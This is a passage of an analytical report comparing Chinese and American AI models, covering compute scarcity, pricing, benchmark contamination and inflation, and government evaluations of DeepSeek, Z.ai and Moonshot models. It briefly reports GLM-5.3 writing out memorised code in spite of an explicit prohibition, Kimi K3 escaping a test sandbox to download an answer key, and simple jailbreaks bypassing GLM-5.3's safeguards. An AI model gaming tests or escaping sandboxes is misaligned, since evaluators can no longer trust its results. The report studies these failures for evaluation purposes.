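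DeepSeek's announcement of V4 in April 2026 is better evidence of scarce computing capacity. The company warned at launch that throughput would be a problem until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems would "ship at scale", according to the South China Morning Post. It gave this warning before customers had tried the model and tied the problem to the supply of a specific chip. DeepSeek had some interest in promoting a Chinese supplier, but admitting that its service would be slow risked driving customers away.

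DeepSeek's next steps only partly fit the warning. In May it made a 75% discount permanent, which would attract more customers and so is a strange choice for a company short of chips. It did not disclose whether more Ascend chips had arrived. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that at the end of June DeepSeek announced prices would double from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, to improve "distribution of resources" and stability. The peak rates that took effect in August were higher than announced: 27 yuan per million output tokens instead of 12, and 9 yuan per million uncached input tokens instead of 6.

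Charging more at busy hours makes sense only if capacity is tight then, so the surcharge is more informative than the general price level. But it could reflect either scarce chips or fast growth. DeepSeek had just released an improved V4-Pro, and raising prices after winning customers with low ones is common business practice. Shan and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and is turning to Huawei for that reason. This is an outside judgment, but it agrees with DeepSeek's own warning in April.

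Z.ai's price rise in February 2026 looks more like a response to demand than a sign of a serious capacity shortage. The company raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%, citing a rapid increase in users, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their old price, so the rise did not reduce the load they were already putting on the machines. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* interpreted the rise as an attempt to profit from the popularity of a new model, which seems right. The rise could also have slowed the growth in load, but a company seriously short of capacity would probably have limited current users too.

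### Subsidy

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to its foreword, "state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute" allow the developers to sustain heavy losses while selling at prices American companies struggle to match. The committees were arguing for an American alternative, but the claim that these companies lose money is well founded. MiniMax alone had an adjusted loss of $251 million in 2025.

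A company can lose money overall without losing money on each token. Serving customers made up only about 13% of MiniMax's spending in the twelve months to September 2025, so even if it had given every token away, its loss on serving them would have equalled only that share of spending. State money that covers research lets a developer set prices without recovering the cost of training. Those prices can be above the running cost and still too low to sustain the company.

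Subsidised computing lowers $r$, the cost of each chip-hour. A developer that gets chips below the market rate can charge less without having a better model or losing money. It can also get more chips for the same money, so an outsider who divides its spending by the market rate will underestimate its computing power.

Neither kind of support explains why V3 was cheap to run for LMSYS, which used H100s in a commercial cloud. For that model at least, most of the low running cost came from the design. There is less reason to be confident about V4-Pro at its discounted price, because DeepSeek was then in a price war with ByteDance and Tencent, large companies that can subsidize AI from their other businesses, and it hasn't published figures for another day like those from February 2025.

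## How benchmark scores come to overstate capability

Outsiders judge the capability of a rival's models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of grading the answers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for leading models come from their own developers, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Markets, however, reacted to R1 and Kimi K3 within days.

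A score can exceed the ability it stands for in at least six ways.

| Cause | What happens | How outsiders can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The model recalls answers | Ask the model to complete a truncated question; write fresh questions that match the old ones |
| Training on close variants | The model gets good at one kind of question without gaining the wider skill | Alter the tasks slightly; compare problems dated before and after training |
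| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the benchmarks that suit its model | Use a set of benchmarks that an outsider chose |
| Favourable settings | The model gets more attempts or better tools than its rivals | Rerun every model under the same settings |
| Many variants, with only the best kept | Luck raises the winner's score | Examine the leaderboard's private records; retest the winner |
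| Exploiting flaws in the test | The model finds the answer without doing the task | Read transcripts of the runs |

A private test set is the usual remedy, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that it closes only one route to inflation.

### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. A simple check is to show the model the start of a test question and see if it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems. The model correctly reconstructed the rest of the question for 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of the text, and for 39.2% when given the first 40%. Mathematical skill can't explain this, because the opening of a problem rarely determines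 the exact wording and numbers that follow. Qwen2.5 models also answered many questions correctly when shown only part of them.

The study investigated why reinforcement learning affected Qwen's maths scores differently from those of Meta's Llama models. If Qwen had memorised the test, some of its apparent gains in reasoning could have come from better recall.

A truncated question still gives the model part of the text, so Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave each of four Chinese base models, which had no post-training, some solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Another question from the same test counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its answer choices and the reference answer.

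| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | GSM8K (school maths) leaked | OpenBookQA (school science) leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

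ERNIE reproduced test questions in their original order, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It had the highest average of the four models before the adjustment and the lowest after it.

The adjusted scores understate ERNIE's ability, because they give no credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered unaided. Its GSM8K score falls from 91 to 17, which is implausibly low for a current model on school arithmetic. The 16.6-point drop in its average is therefore an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed. Undetected leaks could also have inflated the original scores, since a model may have memorised a question without reciting it in this setup. None of the four models recited a complete MATH-500 problem, for example, but that doesn't prove they had never trained on one.

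Contamination can also enter in post-training. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, uses hidden checks to grade a model's output. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, to list its instructions, the list included four vocal ranges that the hidden checks use but the task never mentions. This is weak evidence alone, because choral ranges are fairly standard. But K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3 under the same automated judge. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose experiment Qin and colleagues were repeating, also edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule. K3.1 kept following the old rule, whereas a model that was only guessing at sensible conventions would have followed the edited task.

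### Fresh, reworded and altered questions

Other checks compare a model's scores on old and new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

Good questions are hard to write, so many researchers reword old ones. A model with the skill should do equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on versions of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had contaminated on purpose. Models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the reworded versions, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. Models trained only on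 legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

Rewording can make a question harder, so it is important to subtract the drop in score seen in models that had not trained on the test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even those models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Without the subtraction, nearly every model would have appeared to have trained on the test.

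Rewording can also fail when a model has trained on the reworded questions. It missed all the Llama models trained this way, and only newly written questions exposed the contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark. No method that kept the questions' meaning was reliably more resistant to contamination than the original test across all the benchmarks. A rival's model that passes a rewording check may therefore still have trained on the test.

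Changing what a task requires is a more demanding test. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch and never added to public software projects. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo altered 89 of them to make MaxxBench, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

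Some of these changes look too small to make a task much harder, so the drops suggest that both models had adapted to the original tasks. But without a comparison model known not to have trained on the original tasks, we can't tell how much of the 13 to 16 points comes from familiarity and how much from added difficulty.

### What developers choose to run and report

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On Artificial Analysis's index, whose benchmarks Moonshot did not choose, only Fable 5 and Sol ranked above K3. Moonshot's selection may therefore have favored K3 over Sol, but 19 out of 35 is close to what two equally good models would produce by chance. Moonshot also published many results that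 were worse than Fable's, so it can't have been very selective, though outsiders can't tell how many benchmarks it ran and left out.

Test settings can matter more than the choice of benchmark. To do a long task, a model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, the scaffold affects the score as much as the model's raw ability does.

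The number of attempts is another setting. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, and one success is enough, its expected score is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would score 66% if it had three attempts at each task and needed only one success. The security test ExploitBench is scored somewhat like this. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, each task has three versions, and the model gets credit for whatever it achieves on any of them. Z.ai followed the official rules, but comparing its score with a rival's score from a single attempt would be misleading.

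Developers can also submit many versions of a model and keep the best. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test variants there privately and publish only the winner. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In the study's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, enough for a weaker family of models to overtake a stronger family that entered only one. A 50-point lead on the Arena means winning about 57% of head-to-head votes.

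How much the winning variant's Arena score overstates its capability depends on why the variants' scores differ. If the differences are mostly noise, the winner's advantage will disappear when new visitors vote. If the variants really differ, the winner is better at pleasing Arena visitors, but that advantage may not carry over to other work.

### Getting the answer during the test

A model can also find a shortcut during the test. Irregular, a security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws the testers had planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a finding the model had already made. The tests didn't forbid using memorised code, but doing so let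 the model reach the answer without the skill Irregular wanted to measure.

Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out memorised code. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. A grader that checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Cutting off internet access wouldn't have prevented it, because the code was in the model's weights.

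GLM-5.3 also has real ability. In another set of Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model.

Models with internet access can also find a test's answers online. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that K3 got out of a security test environment and downloaded the answer key. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentioned comparable breaches involving American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Z.ai guarded against this in one of its own tests of GLM-5.3 by limiting the model to a short list of approved websites.

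### Whether one side's scores are more inflated

For a comparison between rivals, the difference in inflation matters more than its size. Suppose a model would answer a share $a$ of the questions correctly without having seen them, and has memorised a random share $m$. Its score is then

$$s = m + (1-m)\,a.$$

If models A and B have memorised the same share, the gap between them is

$$s_A - s_B = (1-m)(a_A - a_B).$$

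Equal contamination keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gap between their scores. Suppose two models could answer 80% and 60% of the questions without having seen them. If each has memorised a random 30% of the test, they score 86% and 72%, so a 20-point gap looks like 14. If only the weaker model had trained on the test, it would match the stronger model's 80% by memorising half the questions.

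Xiao and Cheng found that contamination was mostly equal across models. They tested 47 public models on original and reworded benchmark questions, including Qwen, Yi and InternLM from China and Llama, Gemma and Phi from the United States. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The largest drop on reworded questions was 16.4 points, for a Qwen model on GSM8K. This is reassuring about older models, but the sample includes none released after 2024.

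Scores on problems published before and after training give some evidence that benchmarks overstate the capability of Chinese models more than that of Western ones. AIME, an American maths competition, has new problems every year, and the 2025 exam was about as hard for people as the 2024 one. In Artificial Analysis's results, Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 scored on average 13.7 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and Western models 4.5 points lower. However, the sample was small, and in results from another tester, Vals, the two groups' scores fell by nearly the same percentage.

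Private tests give stronger evidence. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. For recent years, the result was nearly the same when only Chinese open-weight models were compared with closed ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4-Pro, as reported by Live in the Future, show a similar contrast in programming. Some of the difference may come from the testing, because testers often keep private questions secret by running open-weight models on other companies' servers, where faulty software can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which could have inflated the closed models' lead.

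American models also score lower on unfamiliar material. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists GPT-4 and Llama 2 among documented cases of contamination. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of programming tasks from public code but 14.9% of those from private commercial code. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell less, from 22.7% to 17.8%. The private tasks may be harder, but that wouldn't easily explain why GPT-5's score fell so much more than Claude's.

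On programming tests, the effect of harder tasks is easily mistaken for contamination. In February 2026, the SWE-bench Verified scores that Willison reproduced put leading American and Chinese models within a few points of each other, with GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 tied at 72.8%. Three months later, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* gave GPT-5.5 70% on its new tasks, GLM-5.1 18% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 8%. These results do not prove that the Chinese models' earlier scores were inflated, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also got only 10%. DeepSWE's tasks are also much longer, and a harder test can separate models that an easier one cannot.

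DeepSeek's later results point to real progress. V4.1-Flash scored 62.5% on the altered tasks, far above the 8% V4-Pro scored on the originals in May. The two tests used different software and slightly different sets of tasks, but recall of the original solutions can't explain most of such a large rise.

Chinese models have also won on tests their developers could not have seen. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a security company's internal test, which the company built from flaws it had found itself.

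Public benchmarks probably overstate the capability of Chinese open-weight models more than that of the leading American ones, but the size of the overstatement varies greatly by developer. Subtracting five points from every Chinese base model's average would be about right for Xiaomi's MiMo, too much for DeepSeek and probably too little for Baidu. Qin and colleagues could not make the same correction for the leading American models because their check requires a base model, and the American companies keep theirs private.

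## How government institutes test Chinese models

Government testers can run American and Chinese models on the same tasks under the same conditions, and they keep some of those tasks secret. Two institutes have done much of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023 and published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests a wider range of skills. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is a good example of the procedure.

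### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI ran V4-Pro's published weights on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to DeepSeek's service. This kept the questions from DeepSeek and ensured the model didn't change during testing. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the maximum amount of reasoning.

A wrong setting or a software fault can lower a model's scores without producing a visible error. To check for this, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported. This check is sensible but narrow, because GPQA-Diamond consists of separate multiple-choice questions and wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when a model works with tools over many steps.

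For tasks that need tools, CAISI put every model in the same simple scaffold and gave it a fixed budget of "weighted tokens", which count what the model writes more heavily than what it reads:

$$T = t_{\text{output}} + 0.23\,t_{\text{unique input}} + 0.02\,t_{\text{total input}}.$$

Total input can be many times larger than unique input because the model rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million different tokens 20 times each. It uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of one million for two of its tests. The limit for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 500,000.

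CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before it had the results. Two were *held-out benchmarks*, tests whose questions the tester doesn't publish, so that a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. In one of these, PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The other is the "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A few outside parties may have seen these questions.

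| Test | Skill | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 74% | 79% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Programming | 44% | 60% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | No result | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 74% | 79% |
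| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 97% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 96% | 94% | 92% | 99% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's full suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

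The table is more favourable to V4-Pro than that summary. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and was within a point of it on a fifth. Three tests on which it trailed by 14 to 17 points lowered its overall position, and CAISI estimated one of those scores, for the hacking puzzles, from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also published a chart that set DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside tests from its own suite. It had fixed the suite in advance, but the chart included only the tests on which V4-Pro lagged, which made the contrast look starker than it is across all nine.

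### Contamination or a harder test

V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 16 on PortBench, a held-out one. The wider gap on PortBench may mean that DeepSeek trained on SWE-bench Verified or something close to it, and that PortBench shows V4-Pro's real ability, but the difference alone doesn't establish either.

The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, make that conclusion doubtful. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, a drop of 32 points, while V4-Pro's score dropped by 30. If PortBench is harder, that could explain both drops without contamination. OpenAI and DeepSeek could both have trained on SWE-bench questions, but these scores give no reason to think DeepSeek gained more from it.

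The gaps between American models also differ between public and held-out tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds scores for Anthropic's later Opus 4.8, which got 87.1% on the public SWE-bench Verified, 6 points more than GPT-5.5, but only 60.7% on the held-out PortBench, 17 points less. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and was practically level with it on PortBench. Anyone who treats V4-Pro's scores as proof of contamination has at least as much reason to suspect Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that PortBench requires skills that SWE-bench Verified doesn't, and that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at them.

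Some of the gap may also be noise. V4-Pro's PortBench score has a standard error of 5.4 points. If Opus 4.6's standard errors were similar to Opus 4.8's, and all the errors were independent, the gap's growth from 5 points to 16 would be only about one and a half standard errors.

The three maths tests have a different problem. All four models scored at least 90% on them, so the tests barely separate strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini is much weaker than GPT-5.5 overall, yet it trailed by only 3 to 10 points in maths. A developer that reports mostly tests of this kind can make its model look as good as the best models, even if it never trained on the test questions.

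None of this rules out contamination, and V4-Pro may well have been trained on some public test questions, as most large models probably have been. But the contrast between public and held-out scores is much better evidence that V4-Pro was behind the leading American models on some kinds of work than of why DeepSeek's own results looked better.

### The same pattern on public tests

CAISI had already found a similar contrast using only public tests. In September 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1), and V3.1. That November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The table gives scores CAISI published for K2 Thinking and the earlier models.

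| Test | Skill | R1 | V3.1 | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

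K2 Thinking was close to GPT-5 in knowledge and science and slightly ahead on one maths test, but far behind in hacking. The hacking tests were also public, so secrecy can't explain the difference. But they require the model to use tools over a long series of steps, which the other tests don't. PortBench and the hacking puzzles in the V4-Pro evaluation also require such tool use, so the weakness CAISI found in V4-Pro was probably an old one that DeepSeek had only partly overcome.

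The two tables also complicate the claim that V4-Pro was level with GPT-5. V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all three tests that appear in both, by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, about 4 on SMT 2025 and about 3 on GPQA. Unless CAISI retested GPT-5 under newer settings, its verdict must depend on the other tests in its suite. A different mix of tests could have placed V4-Pro well ahead of GPT-5, or further behind.

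### GLM-5.2 and the effect of a prompt

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The model scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, 12 points below Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, well below even Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 beat V4-Pro on the public test but scored slightly lower than it on PortBench, though the PortBench difference is well within the margin of error.

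CAISI again ran the weights on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a maths test, which checked both the compression and the installation.

For the maths benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 with the prompt, ahead of Opus 4.8 and V4-Pro at 95.7%. A 5% drop would have put it behind both. An evaluator who did not know about the prompt would have underestimated the model and could not have detected the mistake from the score.

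### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the set of prompts, tools and token budgets that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's full ability. If model $i$ could score $a_i$ with ideal elicitation and the evaluator's methods miss $e_i \ge 0$ of that, the measured lead of model A over model B is

$$(a_A - e_A) - (a_B - e_B) = (a_A - a_B) + (e_B - e_A).$$

Poor elicitation can only lower a single model's score, but it can raise or lower a model's measured lead over another. An evaluator overstates model A's lead over model B if it elicits less of B's ability than of A's, and understates the lead if it does the reverse. Using the same scaffold and budget for both doesn't guarantee that poor elicitation lowers their scores equally, because one model may need a larger budget or depend more on a particular prompt.

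A test by Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2026 shows how large the shortfall can be. The institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how powerful an attack it builds. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, less than a quarter of the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

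The institute found from the run records that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for any attack it had built there. The model's reasoning was also missing from nearly all the records. The institute changed three settings that controlled whether the software switched on the reasoning mode, kept the reasoning it received, and passed it back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute could not tell which changes had mattered, because it had made them together.

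GLM-5.3's first score was implausibly low enough to prompt an investigation, since the model was supposed to be better than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score rose from 2.80 to 3.37 under the new settings, and the institute had published the lower figure earlier that month. Evaluators are much less likely to notice a shortfall of that size because it looks like an ordinary result.

AISI wrote that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it had not tried to optimise its methods for them. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. To check whether the token limit was distorting the comparison, it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the limit wasn't holding open-weight models back more than closed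 ones, though it doesn't rule out a problem with prompts or tools.

### American models without their safeguards

Developers of closed models add filters that block dangerous requests. In its capability tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI compared it with the American models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, all with these filters off. CAISI's later tests of Kimi K3 also used American models with the filters off.

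Testing American models without their filters is the right choice for estimating a developer's frontier position, because a filter blocks a model's ability without removing it. But it makes the American hacking scores higher than an ordinary customer could expect to achieve. To judge what criminals can do with each model, it is better to compare the filtered American models with the open-weight Chinese ones, which are closer to them in ability.

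CAISI didn't remove refusals that developers had trained into the models themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those too, so CAISI could in principle have understated what GLM-5.2 can do. But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved reverse-engineering software, and AISI got past this by asking again.

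### Whether evaluators agree about GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is useful for comparing evaluators because so many tested it within a few months of its August 2026 release. Several used ExploitBench, for which Z.ai had published its own scores. The table shows 日本時事新聞's figures for GLM-5.3 and the Japanese results as percentages of the 16 points.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, credit combined over three versions of each task | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not tested |
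| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61%, best of three attempts | 38.1% |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings, one attempt | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not retested |

Apart from the failed Japanese run, these scores agree well. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest, as expected when the model keeps the best of three attempts. It is higher than Z.ai's own figure, so Z.ai doesn't seem to have inflated this score, and CAISI doesn't seem to have elicited the model poorly. Both governments put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Opus 4.8 on this test. For comparison, CAISI reported 32% for Kimi K3.

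A high score on ExploitBench is limited evidence of hacking ability. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute pointed out that the flaws are already public, so a model's training data may describe them, and that the test runs V8 without a real browser's other defences.

Evaluators agree less about how far GLM-5.3 is behind the best American models. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking and estimated that it trailed by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives a longer lag. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because evaluators use different tests and different methods of converting scores into months.

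Anthropic found a small gap in attack-building between GLM-5.3 and its own restricted model, Mythos. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, reported a larger gap. Baptista and Chen wrote that in Z.ai's timed test GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

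The gap looked even larger in the multistage attacks that Irregular described in October. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. With so few scenarios, GLM-5.3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%, and GPT-6 Astra's from about 56% to nearly 100%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the two sets of scenarios weren't identical, and GPT-6 Astra's may have been easier.

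Task length probably explains some of the disagreement. ExploitBench gives the model one flaw and the patch that fixes it, while Irregular's scenarios require the model to find its way through a network and recover from its own mistakes. AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks with earlier models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, on the long one. AISI gave the long attack less weight because it had few tests of that kind. It also couldn't tell whether the models had stalled because they lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

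Anthropic's findings call for some caution because it competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. That comparison makes Anthropic's products look good. The paper's finding that GLM-5.3 builds attacks almost as well as Mythos is more awkward for a competitor to publish, though it also supports Anthropic's argument that releasing such models openly is dangerous.

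Other testers support parts of both findings. CAISI and the Japanese institute also found that GLM-5.3 was very good at building attacks, and Pogorelec reported that it refused none of Irregular's tasks. Anthropic's exact bypass rates and the two-point gap with Mythos have less outside support.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

Keeping PortBench private protects it from contamination, but it also means nobody outside CAISI can inspect it for faulty checks, unclear instructions or tasks that happen to suit American models. CAISI also belongs to the department that administers American export controls on AI chips, so a finding that Chinese models are well behind could help justify the department's policy.

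In its V4-Pro evaluation, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and hadn't selected benchmarks by their results. Such a commitment prevents an evaluator from running many tests and publishing only those the rival fails. It doesn't prevent errors within a test, or stop an evaluator from choosing a suite because earlier Chinese models did badly on similar work. Outsiders also have to take CAISI's word that it made the commitment.

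CAISI changed the suite for its GLM-5.2 assessment two months later, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench. That left PortBench as the only held-out capability test. There may be a good practical reason for the change, and it is hard to read as an attempt to make Chinese models look bad, because it removed a test on which V4-Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. But scores from the two suites aren't directly comparable, even if CAISI fixed each suite in advance.

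PortBench's results are some evidence that it is not biased towards American models. GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly below both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and the two Opus models trailed GPT-5.5 by about as much as the Chinese models trailed the Opus models. A test designed to favour American models would be unlikely to separate them so sharply.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services, so the PortBench tasks left its systems only when it tested American models. An American developer that obtained those tasks and trained on them would gain an advantage that no Chinese developer could match. There is no evidence that any did, and Opus 4.8 did not score noticeably higher than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which suggests that Anthropic did not.

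## Turning test scores into a lead measured in months

CAISI summed up its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro by comparing the model with GPT-5, which is about eight months older. Those eight months are a *capability lag*, the time a follower takes to reach a level of measured capability after the leader has reached it. A lag is easier to act on than a test score. AISI, for example, treats the lag in hacking ability as the time defenders have to prepare before the abilities of today's best closed models become available without safeguards.

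To calculate a rival's lag, an analyst combines its model's scores on many tests into one measure of ability, then finds when the leader reached the same level.

### From scores to ability

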